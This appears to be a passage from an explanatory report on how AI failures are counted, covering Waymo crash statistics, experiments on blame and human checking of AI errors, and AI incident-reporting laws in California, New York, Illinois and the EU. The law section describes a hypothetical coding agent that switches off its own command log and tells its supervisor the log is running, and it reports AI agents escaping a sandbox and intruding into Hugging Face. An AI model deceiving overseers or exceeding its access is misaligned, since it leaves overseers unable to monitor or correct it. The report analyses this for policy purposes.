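IIHS tried to solve the counting problem by discarding robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported. Its researchers started with federal reports from 2021 to 2024, then removed duplicates and cases in which the car was not on a public road, the automation was off or no real crash took place. They read the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. They always counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but not a complaint of pain from somebody who then left the scene. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met the standard.

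Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06 that Smart Cities Dive reports from the same study. If the 22% also held for Waymo's driverless cars, an unfiltered count would have been about 5.9 per million miles, making Waymo look almost 50% worse than human drivers.

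The conclusion depends on the researchers' judgment of which crashes people would report, but it would take many errors to overturn it. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 203 reportable crashes in those miles instead of 64, so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 140 for Waymo to match the human rate. Because there were only 64 crashes, chance could put the true reduction anywhere from about 60% to 76%. People also fail to report some crashes that a reasonable person would, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse by comparison.

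The results varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may arise because police record crashes inconsistently. That is plausible, because police there don't have to write up minor crashes between human drivers, which would make the human rate look low. Waymo's own comparison of injury crashes, which depends less on minor collisions, shows its largest advantage in San Francisco.

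That comparison is more recent than IIHS's and covers more driving. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver across five metropolitan areas. The company compares its federal crash reports with police records from the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. The table shows the number of vehicles in crashes per million miles.

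| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. Waymo did not correct the other two rows. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, carried out with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police records. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Its advantage over drivers of newer cars was nearly as large.

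Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but anyone can check them against public files, and IIHS, which coded the crashes itself, found 81% fewer injury crashes. There are better reasons for caution:

- **Empty cars.** Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger aboard, so there were fewer people to hurt. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of the automated ones and 66% of the human ones injured somebody. When Jang counted only automated cars with a passenger, their figure rose to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Waymo responds that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The similar reductions in airbag and injury crashes support this.
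- **Easier driving.** Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Its current cities also have little snow.
- **A low bar.** The human average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.
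- **Too few miles to judge deaths.** Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly one per 90 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would bring about three deaths, too few to separate a safer fleet from a lucky one.
- **One company.** Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and its competitors do not, so no one can calculate comparable rates for them.

The records also come from the companies. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from the operators' written accounts, then checked its answers against other fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model identified only seven from the narrative. Jang attributes the missed cases to the operators' framing. Human readers might do better, but *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS results, acknowledges that coding narratives by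 hand is unsustainable as fleets grow.

### Who gets the blame

Regulators ask whether a car has a defect. Experiments on blame ask whom ordinary people hold responsible, and they point in different directions.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, one driving and the other able to intervene, and each could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both erred, they blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers warned that juries might therefore react too weakly to faulty software in cars controlled jointly by humans and machines, and suggested that federal rules should set the safety standard instead.

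The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car fits this result. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before impact but failed to predict her path, and that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

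In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, Liu and Du (2022) found the opposite asymmetry, with people blaming automation more for causing a crash than they blamed a human for causing an equivalent one. In earlier experiments with Xu, they found that people considered a crash more severe if it involved a self-driving car, even when someone else was at fault.

*Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined that last situation more closely in three experiments with about 5,100 participants. When a self-driving car was in a crash that was not its fault, participants judged its maker more liable than a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car in the same position. The automated car drew their attention, which made them more likely to imagine how it might have avoided the collision. This could affect many real cases, because robotaxis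 are usually the vehicles that get hit. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang studied, automated cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them.

Much of the conflict between these findings comes from who else could be blamed. Awad and colleagues' participants could blame a negligent human inside the car, but a robotaxi has no such person. Their finding that people are lenient toward machines is therefore a better guide to crashes with Level 2 systems, while the results from Liu and Du and from De Freitas and colleagues are more relevant to robotaxis. The findings still conflict for crashes with a single mistake, where Awad and colleagues found that people treated humans and machines similarly and Liu and Du did not. All of these experiments used short hypothetical descriptions, and none shows how much a jury would award.

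### Does one crash change public opinion?

Surveys by the motoring association AAA found that more US drivers were afraid of riding in self-driving cars after Herzberg's death than before it. In late 2017, 63% said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In April 2018, a few weeks after the crash, 73% said so, and the figure was still 71% at the start of 2019.

The apparently lasting ten-point rise may combine a real reaction with a return toward the earlier level, since 78% had been afraid in early 2017, before the crash and the dip that preceded it. The survey also cannot isolate the effect of the Uber crash, because Tesla's Autopilot was in use during a fatal crash in California five days after Herzberg's death.

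The public reacted less visibly to a later crash. In October 2023, a robotaxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and the company then gave regulators a false report. In AAA's yearly survey, the share of respondents afraid of self-driving cars was 68% in early 2023, 66% in early 2024 and 61% in early 2025, so any effect on national opinion was too small or too brief for the survey to detect. AAA has changed its answer options over the years, so these figures are not strictly comparable with those from 2018. The crash had a much larger effect on Cruise. California suspended its permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year.

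People support reporting rules even without a recent disaster. In Consumer Reports' survey of 2,228 US adults in January 2026, 89% said companies should have to tell regulators about collisions and other incidents that endanger safety. The survey had no question about whether human drivers should face the same duty, so it cannot show whether people want a double standard or just more reporting.

The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices, thinks there is a double standard. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, chief executive Jonathan Adkins complained that Americans expect autonomous vehicles "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" of tens of thousands of deaths. He also warned against overreacting to "a single viral video". Crash rates are better than videos for deciding which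 driver is safer overall, but a single event can expose a fault that does not yet show in the rates.

### Violations without a crash

In October 2025, for example, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo after reports that its cars had disobeyed the law near school buses, which US drivers must stop for when the red lights are flashing. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and public schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In one of the Austin cases, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

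These violations involved no reported collision, so the federal order did not require Waymo to report them, and they would not have appeared in any of the crash comparisons above. They became known because the school districts kept their own records.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to correct the software, saying it had finished installing the update by mid-November. The violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

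Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, around 40 million times a year according to the association of state school transportation directors, which extrapolated from one-day counts by bus drivers. No federal agency investigates these passes one by one. The extra attention to Waymo was still useful, because the 25 violations pointed to a fault that thousands of cars might share, and continued monitoring showed that the company's update might not have fixed it. If NHTSA had closed the matter when Waymo announced the update, the recall would have been recorded as a success.

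The school bus records could also support a fairer comparison than crash reports do. The cameras on Austin's buses film any vehicle that passes illegally, so human drivers and Waymo's cars are about equally likely to be caught. Researchers would still need to know how often each encounters a stopped bus to calculate which is more likely to drive past.

Crash counts leave out problems that are harder to compare. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation of hundreds of incidents in which Waymo's cars allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians, drove into floodwater or got in the way of emergency crews. Officials in Austin said Waymo's cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. During a power outage in San Francisco, many of the cars froze at once, a correlated failure that independent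 human drivers would not produce. Waymo told CNN that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

Waymo may be right, but the fraction doesn't measure harm. A patient could die because a stalled robotaxi delayed an ambulance by two minutes, and no one would record a crash. People block ambulances too, but no agency systematically counts how often, so there is no human baseline for comparison. Arizona legislators proposed a bill requiring autonomous vehicle companies to report near misses, which would have provided data for the robotaxi side of such a comparison, but it failed to advance.

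## When do AI errors get less scrutiny than human ones?

A robotaxi's errors are hard to overlook because cameras film them and the law requires companies to report them. When software grades an exercise or screens job applications, the main safeguard is often a person who reviews its output. In experiments, reviewers sometimes leave errors that they would have corrected in a colleague's work, although people also reject correct machine advice. Even when an algorithm's wrongdoing is discovered, it can provoke less anger than a person's, and some of the blame may fall on the people working with the algorithm.

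### Teachers correcting a wrong grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to review a grade. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10 and a checklist marking each of its five answers right or wrong. About half the teachers saw four right answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The rest saw only one right answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. At random, the researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI grader had.

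The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

grading gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it had a gap of 0. The table gives the average gaps and the effect of the AI label, adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county, with its 95% margin of error.

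| Score of 5/10 was | Gap when a colleague gave it | Gap when an AI gave it | Adjusted effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected a harsh score less when they thought it came from an AI. Their corrections were 22% smaller than for a colleague's score after adjustment, and about 14% smaller in the unadjusted averages. The AI label therefore lowered the student's final score by an extra 0.2 or 0.3 points out of 10. That is small compared with the roughly half of the original three-point error that teachers left in place whoever they thought had made it.

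The label had no detectable effect on lenient scores. On its own, this is weak evidence, because the margin of error includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. But when the researchers analyzed both groups together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient scores.

Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The statistical analysis attributes 73% of the label's effect to how able teachers thought the grader was. This explanation is less certain than the main result because teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases, though by a smaller margin when the score was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

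The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but nothing suggests that familiarity with technology made teachers better at overruling the AI. Disliking the idea of AI grading did not protect them from the effect either. On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade, so they would have counted as mildly averse in a preference survey like many of those in the meta-analyses of aversion.

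The checklist made the fair grade almost obvious, so the experiment tested teachers' willingness to overrule a score more than their ability to spot an error. Real exercises have no such checklist, so teachers would probably miss more errors, but the experiment cannot show whether the AI label would then matter more or less.

### Two results that seem to disagree

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) found that people overruled a supposed AI lie detector too often. Their 373 participants each read ten statements about experiences such as surgery or a car accident and judged whether each was true. Each statement appeared with the AI's verdict, which was right either 89% or 54% of the time, depending on the group. Participants answered on the same scale as the AI, from certain lie to certain truth.

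Participants moved an average of 19 points out of 100 toward believing a statement when the AI classified it as a lie, but only 5 points toward disbelieving it when the AI classified it as true. They also departed further from the AI's accusations when it was more confident. The scale partly explains this, since someone who always answered 50 would also be furthest from the AI's most confident verdicts. But it cannot explain why people resisted accusations more than they resisted verdicts of truthfulness.

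Their resistance made the judgments worse. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), here the chance that a randomly chosen true statement is rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. The better AI scored 0.90 alone, but people using it scored 0.76. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to call someone a liar. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at detecting lies departed more from its judgments.

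This experiment does not contradict the one with teachers, because nobody received an accusation from a human. Participants might have rejected a police officer's accusation just as readily, or more so. The teachers' experiment compared responses to the same error under two labels, whereas this one measured how far people's judgments departed from a machine's. Teachers could also count the correct answers, but someone reading a stranger's account of an operation had little to check it against.

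The other study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the advice led cadets to switch to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0% of the time. Both groups "rejected" correct advice far more often, cadets in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%.

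These figures suggest that people are much more likely to distrust a good AI than to trust a bad one, but the figures exaggerate the difference. Kahn and colleagues counted participants as following advice only if they switched their answer. The number of rounds in the calculation is almost exactly what it would be if they had counted every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet whose first answer was correct and matched the AI's would count as rejecting correct advice. This probably happened often, since cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly.

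The percentages for wrong advice also look low because they include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the researchers used a model to estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Cadets had received more training in both AI and military decisions, but the researchers could not isolate its effect. The public had also answered three years earlier, in 2022.

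On this task, people treated AI and human advice much alike. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% of rounds with advice from a human analyst. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The aircraft experiment tested only errors of commission, in which someone acts on a machine's wrong advice. It did not test errors of omission, in which the machine raises no alarm and the person relying on it misses the problem. In rounds without advice, participants could not reconsider their answer. Omissions may well be the larger source of unnoticed AI errors, since a person who gets no alarm has nothing to question. To study them, researchers need a machine that misses problems. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, simulated one by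 giving six radiologists sham AI results for 90 chest X-rays, including four in which the AI wrongly indicated that the patient needed no follow-up scan. A pilot with so few cases can show that omissions mislead people, but it is too small to measure how often they do.

### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

Even when people notice an AI error, they may not react strongly enough to penalize anyone. Amazon developed an algorithm for screening job applicants that marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The company abandoned the algorithm and said it had never used it. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues based experiments on this case in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In the first, 240 Americans read about hiring decisions that discriminated against women. Some were told that a human resources specialist had rated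 the résumés, and others that an algorithm had.

Across eight studies, participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company responsible. In the last study, they were also less likely to find the company legally liable. The samples included a roughly representative group of British adults and more than 150 technology workers in Norway. Even the Norwegian workers who knew more about AI were less outraged by the algorithm than by a person.

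Bigman and colleagues attribute the difference to people's doubt that an algorithm can be motivated by prejudice. Participants were angrier at a discriminatory algorithm when male programmers at a company known for sexism had created it. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when employees did.

This fits César Hidalgo's finding that intention affects how people judge humans but not how they judge machines. People judge a human less harshly for an accident because it was unintended, and more harshly for discrimination because it suggests a bad motive. One prejudiced recruiter might therefore anger people more than software that turns away far more women.

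Participants may be right that an algorithm has no ill will toward women, but the rejected applicants lose just as much as if a person had rejected them, and the company still chose the software. So it is harder to defend holding the company less liable than being less angry at the algorithm.

Other research has found similar leniency. *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* cites several psychological studies in which people tolerated immoral decisions more when AI made them. *For Me or Against Me?* reports that people react less negatively to an unfavorable decision about themselves if it came from an AI, because they think the AI is fairer. Those decisions need not have been discriminatory, so this is a related result, not a replication. But it may matter more for scrutiny, because a rejected applicant is one of the few people with a reason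 to question the decision, and one who assumes the software was fair is less likely to complain.

### Blame for the person beside the machine

When a person and a machine work together, people may notice an error but blame the wrong one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame, even if they had little control over what it did. The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Uber crash in Tempe, only partly fits this description, because Vasquez had been looking at a phone.

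Experiments can remove that complication by giving no hint of who was at fault. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 participants read about an employee who processed bank loans with either a human or an AI teammate. Something went wrong; for example, the team discriminated against applicants. Participants rated the employee's responsibility from 0 to 100, in some cases imagining that they were the employee.

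| What went wrong | Whose responsibility | With a human teammate | With an AI teammate | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | One's own | 41 | 48 | 0.24 |
| Irresponsible lending | Another employee's | 51 | 66 | 0.71 |
| Filing error | Another employee's | 54 | 65 | 0.60 |
| Irresponsible lending | One's own | 48 | 59 | 0.52 |
| Discrimination | Another employee's | 55 | 64 | 0.40 |
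| Discrimination | One's own | 45 | 56 | 0.46 |

In every comparison, people held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI. They even held themselves more responsible, although they had done nothing wrong in the scenario and could have blamed the software. Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy, arguing that people see the AI as working within limits set by others and so look for the person who could have questioned or overruled it. If that is right, the effect may weaken as AI systems do longer tasks with less supervision.

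The consistency is encouraging, but every scenario involved a bank loan. The researchers also did not preregister their predictions, which leaves more room for choices that favor the expected result. The experiments measured ratings of responsibility, not decisions to discipline someone.

A similar shift inside companies would affect their records as well as the employee. If a bank decides that its loan officer should have caught the software's error, it may retrain the officer and leave the software running in every other branch. The bank would then record the incident as a human error.

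### Distrusting an AI without catching its errors

Blaming a person who works with an AI for its mistake is reasonable only if they could have caught it. A large experiment with radiologists suggests that even people who give little weight to an AI's advice are not good at catching its mistakes.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimate. To measure accuracy, they counted a disease as present if five experienced chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' answers about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. But giving them the patient's clinical history reduced their error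 by 4%.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the two sources. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the disease is present:

log-odds with AI = 0.26 × evidence from AI + 0.88 × log-odds without AI

An ideal reasoner would give both terms a weight of 1, after removing any overlap between them. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply the odds by ten. The ideal reasoner would raise the estimate to 71%, but by this formula the radiologist would raise it to only 35%. That is too small a change if the AI is right, and still a move toward its error if it is wrong. A low weight reduces the influence of good and bad advice alike, so it doesn't help the radiologist identify which advice is wrong.

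The radiologists also overlooked how much the AI's evidence overlapped with their own. Both assessments were based on the same X-ray, so when the AI flagged a shadow that the radiologist had already considered, its prediction was only partly new information. Radiologists treated it as an independent opinion and so counted some of the evidence twice. This helps explain why the AI improved their estimates when it was confident that a disease was absent but worsened them when it was uncertain.

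Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data on 140 of the radiologists to examine how the AI's mistakes affected their accuracy. On a scale of 0 to 100, AI estimates within 20 points of the specialists' reduced the radiologists' average error by 0.7 points, while estimates off by more than 80 points increased it by 16.8. Such large mistakes were rare, but they most needed a human check. A radiologist's years of experience, chest specialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit from the AI, so a hospital could not use these traits to choose good checkers.

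Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate. That would save radiologists' time and keep their judgments independent of the AI. But nobody would check the cases the AI handled alone, so a hospital would need to audit a sample to know how often the AI was wrong.

### Where to expect too little checking

People cannot correct an AI's error if they cannot tell what the right answer is. Members of the public in the aircraft experiment got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they often had little basis for overruling the AI. The teachers had a checklist but still left about half the error in place. In many jobs, the checker doesn't see the decisions that matter most. A hiring manager who interviews the ten applicants an algorithm selected may notice that one is unqualified, but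 will never meet the good applicants it rejected.

People also check a machine less when it seems competent. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly been tested extensively, compared with 4.6% when testing was still under way. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave too little weight to an AI's predictions, yet put in less effort when the AI was confident. The paper attributes the low weight mostly to people's overconfidence in their own information. People can therefore overrate their own judgment and still check the machine too little. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

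More accurate AI could therefore make the remaining errors less likely to be caught. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and its checkers catch half, leaving 50. A better version makes only 20 errors in the same number of decisions, but its checkers have relaxed and catch two, leaving 18. The new version is safer, but 90% of its errors go unnoticed, up from 50%. Recorded errors have also fallen from 50 to two, so anyone relying on the records would think the error rate had fallen by a factor of 25, when it had fallen by a factor of five.

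The direction of an error matters too, but its effect depends on the task. Teachers deferred more to an AI's harsh scores, while people judging honesty resisted an AI's accusations. Among the radiologists, overestimates of disease did more damage than underestimates of the same size. Direction also determines whether the person being judged has a reason to complain. A student may appeal an unfairly low grade if they can see how the grader marked the work, but probably won't report an undeserved pass. Schools that look for AI grading errors only in appeals will therefore miss most of the lenient ones.

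Workload is an obvious reason for too little checking, but these experiments hardly tested it. Each teacher reviewed a single exercise, and the radiologists had no time limit. Goulas and colleagues think that time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely more on an AI or trust their own judgment instead. Greater reliance on the AI seems more likely where a school adopts it to save time. If a teacher needs five minutes to grade an exercise properly, grading 120 takes ten hours. Checking every AI grade just as carefully would take as long, so the school can save most of that time only if teachers accept most of the grades without a full check.

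## How does an AI failure get onto the record?

An AI failure reaches a public record only if someone notices it, traces it to an AI system, decides that it meets a legal or editorial definition, and files a report that others can read. If a teacher accepts an AI's wrong grade without checking it, for example, nobody will count the error. Robotaxi crashes usually pass all of these steps because the cars have sensors and NHTSA requires companies to report crashes, but most other AI failures don't. State laws on the most capable models cover only extreme events, and the best-known public counts of AI incidents depend largely on what journalists decided to cover.

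### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of the most capable AI models to report any "critical safety incident". All three laws define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Only California's law is in force so far. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), as does most of Illinois's, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

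The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The table shows the four kinds of event that their developers must report.

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them | Death or bodily injury |
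| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm from a risk on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| The developer loses control of the model | Death or bodily injury |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but other conditions apply |

A catastrophic risk must also have one of three causes: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

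Under these definitions, a developer wouldn't have to report a foreign government's theft of a frontier model's weights unless the theft injured someone or led to a catastrophe. The law's whistleblower section uses a wider definition that also includes stolen weights that cause only property damage, but that definition determines which employees the law protects, not what developers must report.

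The fourth category is the only one that can produce a report before anyone is hurt. Suppose a company's coding agent switches off the log of its own commands and tells its supervisor that the log is running. The company would have to report this only if all of the following were true:

- The agent used deceptive techniques against the developer, and not just against a customer.
- It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
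- It was not in an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior.
- Its conduct demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The third condition excludes only deception during tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, so deception during a test of hacking ability could still be reportable. The last condition is probably the hardest to meet, because switching off a log does not by itself show that a disaster on the required scale has become more likely. A report is also less likely because all four conditions must be met. If a developer gave each one an independent 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 24%.

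Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or what its behavior implies about future risk, without investigating further. Incident reports are supposed to produce that information, so it makes little sense to require it before a report is due. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even without harm. A wider definition would bring in more false alarms, but the added burden seems modest because a report in California needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model.

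### Deadlines, penalties and secrecy

A California developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A California Assembly committee analysis incorrectly describes the 15 days as running from the incident itself. Because they run from discovery, the deadline never starts for incidents that a developer fails to discover by not looking for them.

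Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learn enough to reasonably believe that it occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). That period could begin well before an internal investigation concludes. California's law does not define "discovering". Illinois developers must report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. New York also sets a 72-hour deadline. A new office within its Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, which must contain the same four items as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

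All frontier developers in California must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for not reporting. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company it applies to, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. New York's fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which predates the final amendments. If a company expects to lose customers or have a product delayed when an incident becomes public, fines of this size give it little reason to report a doubtful case.

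Even a correctly filed report will not be public, because California exempts the reports from public records requests. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but those copies may omit whatever companies call trade secrets, CalMatters (2025) reported. Legislators justified the exemption by arguing that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep an unpatched weakness secret, but a weaker reason to withhold a count of the reports.

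From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymized and aggregated. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review reports from developers, so some public reports may never enter the summary.

California does not appear to have published any count of reports yet. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to the confidential reporting portal but gives no totals, and a state register, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first summary as due on January 1. The best public evidence about how the law works comes from a legislative hearing in August 2026. According to Mission Local, a state official testified that the July intrusion by OpenAI's AI agents into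 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, "did not meet the threshold". The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

If the first summary contains no incidents, it will be hard to interpret. There may have been none, or developers may have missed them or judged that they fell short of the definition. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* similarly notes that when companies have disclosed no escapes by their models, that doesn't mean none occurred.

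Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries could include behavior that falls short of a critical safety incident, but they won't add to the incident count.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that include broader incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

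### Europe's wider definition

The European Union's AI Act has a broader category, the "serious incident". It covers cases where an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Hiring software that illegally discriminates against women could therefore cause a serious incident in the EU, but not a critical safety incident in California.

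The EU AI Act requires two groups of providers to report serious incidents. Under Article 73, providers of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and medicine, must report to national authorities. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets specific deadlines for reporting under Article 55 for the companies that sign it.

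| Type of serious incident | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as copying of the model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days | 15 days |

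These are the deadlines for a first report, but Article 73 requires a provider to report as soon as it has established that a link between its system and the incident is reasonably likely. The code also asks companies for follow-up reports until they have resolved the incident.

The 2026 amendment to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and grading, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until those dates. The amendment did not postpone the duty for general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025.

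European regulators will therefore probably learn of some events that California's will not, especially thefts of model weights. But the AI Office must protect companies' confidential information, and the Act does not require it to publish individual reports. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78 allows the Commission to share such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so American officials might learn of an American company's incident from the Commission.

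### Databases built from the news

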